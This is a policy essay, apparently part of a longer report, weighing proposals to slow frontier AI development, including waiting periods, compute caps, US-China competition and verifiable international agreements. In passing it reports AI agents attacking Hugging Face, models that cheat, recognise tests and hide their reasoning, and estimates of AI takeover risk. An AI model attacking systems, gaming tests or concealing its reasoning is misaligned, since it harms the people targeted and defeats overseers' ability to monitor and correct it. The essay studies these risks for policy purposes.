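Perplexity's precision does not make it a good measure of danger. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

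In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) concedes that if-then commitments are often vague and poorly justified. He defends them as early versions that companies can try out and improve, since rigorous risk management could take decades to develop. He would judge companies by how often they revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a good argument for starting with imperfect thresholds, but a weaker one for letting companies control the revisions, because Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed the pledge that would have been most burdensome to keep.

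### Who grades, and who gains

An independent regulator would stop companies from setting their own thresholds and grading their own models, but it would not make the tests better. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the leading companies already test their models and use outside testers, so a legal duty to test adds little unless failure has consequences. 80,000 Hours says that a checkpoint usually applies when a model is already close to dangerous, and by then thieves could steal it. Testing partly trained models more often or lowering the threshold would help, but either change would also stop more models that turn out to be harmless.

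Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who thinks that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei's June proposal does limit those officials' powers, though no wording can guarantee that a government will use them fairly.

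The worry that these rules would favor incumbents is reasonable. If compliance costs $20 million, it adds 20% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 2% to that of a $1 billion run. A computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, including those that build products on other companies' models, but not a smaller developer trying to catch up with the frontier.

On the other hand, the leading companies normally reach a capability threshold first, so they would have to stop until somebody developed the missing safeguard. If a leader published the method, smaller rivals could then use it. Whether licensing protects incumbents therefore depends partly on whether the regulator makes them share what they learn. The regulator could publish the safety cases it accepts, without details that would help an attacker, so that newcomers would not have to work out every argument themselves.

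## Slowing the whole frontier to give safety research time

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow at every frontier company. Unlike a conditional rule, which stops one developer when one of its models reaches a dangerous level, pacing can begin before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. It doesn't have to stop development completely. Even if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's chatbots, as Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

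### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on shared safety rules. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company paused.

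Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

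This is a good reason to doubt that a pause in 2023 would have produced much technical research. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the letter, because governments can set up testing bodies, audits and incident reporting without a deceptive model to study. Much of that was still voluntary or missing when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three years later.

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, and does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Ilya Sutskever,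 who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team, added in a personal comment that pacing works only internationally and could make things worse if done badly.

Company leaders went further in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). A few days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

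Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that Amodei therefore wants an exemption from the US government. It also points out that embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic promised to take alone, let outsiders see what the company does but don't slow it down. By the time Amodei published his second essay, on 30 November, Anthropic had delayed one training run and adopted a short waiting period.

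### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He does not object to using AI to write code for filtering data or to make chips run more efficiently, as companies have done for years. But for 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a much more capable model, the law would forbid using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

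Anthropic is trying a 14-day version in which safety researchers can use the new model but capability researchers cannot. The experiment came weeks after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström worked out how little time this would buy. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing the ability to stop its AI. He also assumes that no progress happens during each wait and that the company cannot catch up afterwards. The total delay is then

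$$6 \times 14 = 84 \text{ days},$$

or less than three months. He considers six generations an optimistic guess.

The delay would be shorter if research continued with older models during the wait. Let *n* be the number of generations, *w* the length of each wait, and *v* the speed of research during the wait as a fraction of its speed with the new model. Then

$$\text{delay} = n\,w\,(1 - v).$$

Häggström's calculation sets *v* to zero. The table also shows the result for an illustrative *v* of 0.75. Its last row uses a suggestion by Lifland and colleagues that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

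| Waiting period | Total delay if research stops during each wait | Total delay if research continues at 75% speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 21 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 135 days |
| 9 months | 54 months | 13.5 months |

Even the 90-day wait would provide Amodei's "extra year or two" only if research nearly stopped during each wait. But these totals leave out the main purpose of a waiting period, which is to slow progress most in the situation Amodei fears, when automation greatly speeds up development. If a new generation takes a year to build, a 90-day wait makes a modest difference. If automation shortens that to two weeks, the same wait limits the company to about three or four generations a year instead of 26.

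A company could weaken the rule by releasing improvements in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". Someone also needs to check which work qualifies for the safety exemption, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides this for itself. A waiting period also would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were not building a successor.

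### Limiting research compute

Governments could instead limit how much compute a company can use to train one model, and raise the limit slowly. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly with a fraction of the compute. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a limit that rose by 50% a year would still let effective training compute triple each year.

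A cap on all the compute a company uses for capability research would also slow the search for better methods, because companies find them through experiments. Reserving most compute for customers and safety work would act as such a cap. The simplest option from Lifland and colleagues would temporarily halt improvement at the frontier by making companies use all their compute to serve outside users. They say the US government could require some form of pacing with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

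Taken literally, a rule that all compute must serve outside users would also stop companies from running their own safety experiments. Outsiders could still study the models they were allowed to use, but not the newest unreleased ones. Lifland and colleagues treat this option as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

### Thresholds first, then reallocation

The Institute for Progress, an American innovation policy think tank, favors preparing to slow AI development but not slowing it yet. Its researchers Fist and Khan find strong evidence that AI is getting better at the software engineering involved in AI research. The evidence is less clear for "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. They cite a simple METR forecast in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But scarce compute or diminishing returns could keep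 progress at its present rate.

Under Fist and colleagues' plan, a company whose automated research crosses a set threshold of severe risk gets incentives to move resources into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want any policy to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to impose little burden if the danger never appears, and to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

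Unlike a plain slowdown, this plan gives companies a reason to put the freed staff and chips to good use. Its main weakness is that a legislature may take months to agree on an incentive, while a company may go from the threshold to a dangerous system in weeks if automated research speeds up sharply. Fist and colleagues say the strategy would be impossible to implement without preparation. The incentives would also have to outweigh the commercial value of leading the field.

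Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, for example less than a 1% existential risk per month. Companies could then advance quickly when they had a strong safety case, and would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. But a company that stayed at the 1% limit for a year would create a total risk of

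$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%.$$

Few people would accept such a risk from any other industry. More importantly, nobody can yet measure it accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government because these estimates are subjective.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, requiring safeguards at successive thresholds and limiting how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit on intelligence could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

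This proposal would still apply after researchers had solved alignment, so it addresses a danger that most other proposals leave out. It is also the least developed of the proposals. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company broke it. They rely on standards that companies agree on and give governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the limits in law. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

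A limit on each model's intelligence would also miss dangers that come from the number of agents and their speed. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A company could keep every model below the limit and still run a million copies that work much faster than people and share what they learn. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki call for an international body with a broader power to slow frontier development if necessary.

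### From no slowdown to a ban

President Trump opposes a slowdown. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warnings that strict rules could slow American progress and that China could catch up. He responded to Amodei's first essay by saying "Whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

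Slowing down would have a downside even if every country took part. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. Better use of existing models would prevent some of them, but probably not all, since he expects much of the benefit to come from more capable models.

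People who want to prepare now and decide later can point to this drawback and to the uncertainty about automated research. Paul Christiano thinks there is too little time to put off the decision. In the lectures he and Wiblin published, he argues that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and something like an even chance of one if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He says these numbers are subjective and that no quantitative model supports them. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, rules and risk management to slow down much more sharply when it matters most. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

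Voluntary restraint may also get harder as companies automate their research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. Rodriguez explains that a company pausing for a month today falls about a month behind its rivals. If a rival had fully automated its research, the same pause might put the company several months behind, and the gap would keep growing.

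Häggström wants companies to stop. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough. After reading about the 14-day wait, he concluded that Amodei's offer amounted to slowing only to 85. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do.

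Others want governments to impose the stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Legislators introduced bills for a ban in the British Parliament and the US Congress in September 2026. No government had enacted one by October 2026.

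Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason applies only if some countries don't stop. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible. The case for a slowdown over an indefinite pause depends largely on expecting a year or two of work to produce adequate safeguards.

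### When extra time makes AI safer

All the proposals for slowing down assume that safety research will continue in the meantime. If rules make capability research *k* times slower, dangerous systems take *k* times as long to arrive. If safety research meanwhile runs at a fraction *q* of its former speed, the slowdown lets researchers finish more safety work before the danger arrives only when

$$q\,k > 1.$$

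In the earlier example, six years of safety work remained and dangerous systems were three years away. Halving the speed of capability research would give researchers six years, exactly enough if safety research continued at full speed. If safety research slowed to 70% of full speed, they would complete 4.2 years of the work, which is more than the three they would complete without the slowdown but still too little. If it slowed to 40%, they would complete only 2.4 years, so the slowdown would do harm.

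Slowing the frontier might also slow safety research, which needs more capable models to study. Amodei's comparison with bacteria can be used against him here, since researchers in 2028 may learn equally little from the models of 2026 about the systems they are trying to control. But current models cheat, recognise tests and hide some of their reasoning, and researchers don't have reliable fixes, which probably leaves enough to study for a year or two. The objection is stronger against a long halt, and it favours letting capability advance in small steps once people understand the models they have.

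A halt could also lead to a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose the compute used for companies' largest training runs normally grows fourfold each year, and companies keep buying chips during a two-year halt. Their first new model could then use 16 times as much compute as the last. Researchers would have had two more years to study the old models, but no chance to study models of intermediate scale. Häggström explicitly leaves this "overhang" out of his 84-day figure, and including it would lower the figure. A limit that rises gradually avoids most of the jump, so a halt with a fixed end date and no limit afterward is particularly risky.

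Finally, companies might not use the time for safety research. A developer that cannot train a larger model can move its engineers to products instead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time for alignment, interpretability, more testing, and running AI companies with fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of how a company uses such time. The company planned to fix security flaws, build tightly restricted computing clusters, clean its training data and replace outside software with its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. This work could prevent incidents like those of July, but most of it is careful engineering, and six weeks of it is little evidence of whether a longer slowdown would solve the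 harder research problems. A law could make a slowdown more likely to be useful by also requiring companies to devote a share of their compute to safety research.

### The pause in genetic engineering, 1974–75

Biologists once stopped part of their own research before anyone had been hurt. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, with DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, though they had no proof that they would.

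The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

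By most accounts, biologists kept to the pause. It covered only a few experiments, so they could continue most of their research. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of those depended on public grants, so funders could enforce the rules. The commercial stakes were also small, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. The planned conference also gave biologists reason to expect the pause to end soon.

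AI development is similar in that only a few companies can train frontier models. But those companies pay for their own research, and a general slowdown would restrict their main business. Their employees' statement also asked for less than Berg's letter, in which he and his colleagues promised to put off their own experiments. The employees asked a government to develop tools for a later slowdown.

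The biologists also had a fairly good idea of how to use their seven months. They already knew how to contain dangerous microbes and needed to decide which precautions suited which experiments. AI companies can restrict their systems in a similar way, but nobody yet has a reliable way to align a much more capable model, and a conference could not produce one.

A narrow rule against letting a new model build its successor without human involvement would resemble the 1974 pause more than a general slowdown would. Amodei already thinks no company should allow this, and AI cannot do it yet, so companies would give up little by agreeing now, but much more if they waited until it was possible and profitable.

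## Competition between states, and agreements that can be checked

Many people in Washington expect China to gain power if the United States alone slows AI development, a concern that the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 did not have about rival countries. They argue that dangerous systems would arrive almost as soon as before, and China would have them first. Amodei partly agrees. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. How much democracies can slow down without being overtaken depends on how far behind China is and how much Chinese developers rely on American work.

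### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it is not the time China would need to reach today's American level. Estimating that would require forecasting chips, talent and much else.

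Other estimates are similar. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* puts the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the gap may have been growing again later in 2026, perhaps to nine months.

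In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. It calls following closely "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. The best-known method is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, reuse proven efficiency gains, or steal secrets.

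The longer figure relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 of those months.

### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk first considers a rule that limits what American companies put into development, such as compute or automated research. It expects such a rule to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further gain in capability requires multiplying the amount of compute. A simple extension of the institute's estimate shows how this works. Sixteen is two doublings of four, or four doublings of one, so if 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. With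 *r* times as much compute as China, the American lead without any following would be, in months,

$$\text{lead} = 3.25 \times \log_2 r.$$

The table shows the lead that remains if following recovers half of it, as in the institute's estimate, or always recovers 6.5 months.

| Compute that American companies give up | *r* | Lead without following | Lead if following recovers half | Lead if following recovers 6.5 months |
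|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three quarters | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The table supports ChinaTalk's conclusion for a moderate cut but not for a very large one. It also assumes that compute on both sides keeps growing at the same rate after the cut. If a rule froze American compute while China's continued to grow, the lead would keep shrinking.

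In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies can keep building but must hold each model back longer for safety tests. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and a Chinese developer matches it in July by learning from it. If the company waits until July to release the model, the Chinese developer matches it the following January. The gap between released models stays at six months, but the gap between the best models inside companies grows to twelve. The benefit has a limit, because a Chinese developer working alone would reach the same level after about 13 months.

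A release delay gives outsiders time to test a model and prepare for its effects. But it doesn't slow capability research, so dangerous systems would start running inside companies just as early.

### How reliable these estimates are

Chinese developers may distill American models for convenience rather than out of necessity. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that they could pay experts in China for training data of similar quality. It also argues that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that distillation mostly prepares a model for this stage. If so, losing access to American models would set China back by less than 6.5 months.

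Chinese companies also make their own discoveries. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan describes methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that greatly reduce the compute a model needs to process long texts. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find such methods at least as quickly. It adds that American companies can use the Chinese discoveries too.

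An average lag may also overstate the American lead where it matters most. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in programming by AI agents, the ability that could help a model build its successor or break into computers. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese developers can train on both and check the code by running it.

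American companies have recently made copying harder. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, the American lead should grow, but China would also depend less on American releases. That would weaken ChinaTalk's argument that a slowdown would also hold China back.

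A complete American halt would be riskier than either scenario because Chinese developers could still learn from every model already released. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It might advance more slowly after that because it would have no competitor ahead of it to follow.

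### Whether any lead would be large enough

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* gives the military version of this argument, which is that a country with much better models might be able to hack another's banks while its own defences held. The victim then could not deter the attack by threatening to retaliate in kind.

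Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian also thinks popular accounts exaggerate several of China's advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a shortage of advanced chips limits its AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

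Some expert forecasts have also overestimated China's progress. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145, a difference of roughly six months at the recent rate of progress.

Qian shows that fear of China can be used against any regulation, but does not show that a lead is unimportant. On the available estimates, the United States could probably slow down by a few months on its own without losing its lead. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment research is longer than China's current lag, so China would also have to slow down, either because it had fewer American advances to follow or because it had agreed to.

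Many safety rules cost much less than a long slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that requirements such as publishing a safety policy and testing for dangerous abilities were cheap. Fear of losing the race is a much weaker reason to reject such rules than to reject a long slowdown.

### What China has said about pacing

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded to Amodei's September essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*. The experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, consider the call for a slowdown an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, who studies the telecommunications industry, says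 that American companies want everyone else to slow down without doing so themselves.

Amodei's essay gives some grounds for this suspicion. It calls for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, and says that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies now describe distillation, a widely accepted technique, as theft and a threat to national security.

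The Global Times experts want major economies to coordinate more closely on AI, but newspaper comments and a spokesman's reply don't show what Chinese negotiators would accept in return for equal limits on American companies.

### Export controls and stolen models

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. In late 2026, the US government tightened its rules on renting these chips to Chinese customers through foreign data centres. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, postponed releases as a result.

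Anthropic argues that closing the remaining loopholes and stopping distillation could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit commercially from both measures. But if the estimate is right, the United States could slow down for much longer without being overtaken.

Companies must also protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. If a company withholds a dangerous model for a year but a thief takes the weights after a week, the delay lasts only a week. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), companies have invested heavily in preventing such theft, but distillation gets around these defences because it needs only the model's answers.

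Export controls may make an agreement harder to reach. In *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, Triolo describes the objection that broad restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance, and notes that China has responded with its own restrictions on critical minerals. DeepSeek is already moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If China made all its own chips, foreign inspectors would have fewer independent records to check its declarations against.

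The controls also target AI hardware, as many safety proposals do. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI through its hardware, which first became popular among people working on alignment. American officials then increasingly applied it to China. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that a new system for counting chips would serve the same purpose as the controls.

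Noahpinion takes the opposite view, that China is more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. A country that is behind would gain from a limit on the leading country, but it could also refuse an agreement that would keep it behind permanently. A large lead therefore helps only if the leading country offers to give something up.

### What an agreement would have to count

To check that the other side is keeping to a limit on AI development, each side needs to know how many advanced chips the other has, which data centres hold them, and what the chips are being used for. Very few companies make these chips or the equipment to produce them, so inspectors could begin with production and sales records. They would compare these records with the chips each country declares, then use satellite images and electricity consumption to look for undeclared data centres.

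Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one, and they may have to identify the abilities a company is training. Ideally the chips would report this without revealing trade secrets. But a government that controls the building where the chips are housed could fake the reports or extract the chips' secret keys, and the technology to prevent this is not ready. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on this technology so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements.

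*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could check an agreement to slow AI down without waiting for better chips. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of every computing job, question staff, and use AI to search the records for violations. Companies already keep most of these records. An inspector could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether any was training a forbidden model or letting agents do AI research unsupervised.

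The obvious objection is that Chinese and American inspectors would learn how the other country's models work. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies and departing staff already reveal much of this. They compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. But an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build a better one, whereas an AI company's code and training records are its most valuable secrets. Anthropic withholds the design of its models even from METR, an evaluator it chose, and would presumably object much more strongly to sharing it with Chinese officials.

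On-site inspection is therefore possible with today's technology, but companies would have to give up a lot of secrecy. Better chip monitoring would let them keep more of it.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a complete draft of an international agreement. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. People could still use existing AI.

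The draft measures a training run by its total number of calculations. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the maximum, and California's law on frontier models starts to apply at 100 times the maximum.

Inspectors would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how people use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip does 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. A thousand hidden chips would take only 23 days, so the agreement depends on finding almost all chips.

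Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After *n* years, a run at the legal maximum would be worth

$$10^{24} \times 3^n$$

of today's calculations. After four years that is 81 times the original limit. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make violations harder to detect. Between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

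The research ban is one of the weakest parts of the plan. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, but a researcher can work on an algorithm almost anywhere. Officials would also have to decide which safety research to allow, since some of it makes models more capable. Scher and colleagues don't like restricting research but see no alternative, because a limit on compute alone would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers.

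Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project. These measures might work against a small country. If the United States or China openly withdrew, the other could do little beyond diplomacy and sanctions without risking a serious conflict between nuclear powers.

The draft may also be partly out of date. It mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues warn that more invasive controls on the use of AI would be needed once a system could substantially automate AI development. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. An agreement signed now would probably have to limit what existing models may work on.

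Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are unwilling to sign such an agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later. These first steps would be useful even to people who think a decades-long halt is unnecessary.

### Sharing research without limiting development

Countries can cooperate on safety research without agreeing to slow down. In April 2025 and May 2026, Singapore brought together researchers from several countries to agree on which safety problems were most urgent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They included staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

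Bengio and colleagues call safety research an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. If a Chinese researcher publishes a better way to detect a deceptive model, American companies can use it and China loses little. Nobody needs to inspect a data centre to confirm that the research was shared. A limit on training does need checking, because a country that obeys it falls behind if its rival cheats.

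The 2025 document covered risk assessment, safer development, and control after deployment. The 2026 version adds society's resilience as a fourth area and gives more attention to AI agents, because companies released many more of them in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. It also calls for clear "red lines" for loss of control and secure ways for outsiders to test models, both of which would help negotiators write an enforceable agreement. But it describes itself as "not a policy document", and it doesn't bind the companies or countries whose employees contributed. It could help researchers develop safeguards sooner, but it does nothing to delay dangerous systems.

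The two governments have since begun to talk directly. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. The two sides were to hold another exchange by November.

An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the US government was responsible. The channel doesn't limit what either country may build, but regular talks could produce the shared definitions and contacts that a later limit would need.

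### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of countries agreeing to restrict a profitable technology. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out almost all CFC production.

Some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed also exist for AI. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few companies make advanced chips. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and control of the chip supply could put similar pressure on countries that refused an AI agreement. Its members could also tighten the limits as scientists learned more. An AI agreement would need the same flexibility, because better algorithms keep weakening its thresholds.

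But chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs. Nobody has a safe substitute that offers the same commercial and military advantages as a much more capable AI system. Countries also gained no military advantage from making CFCs in secret, and poorer countries received extra time and money to give them up.

Cheating was easier to detect as well. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air in South Korea and Japan. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, so an AI agreement would depend much more on inspectors whom both governments let in.

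## When governments act in time

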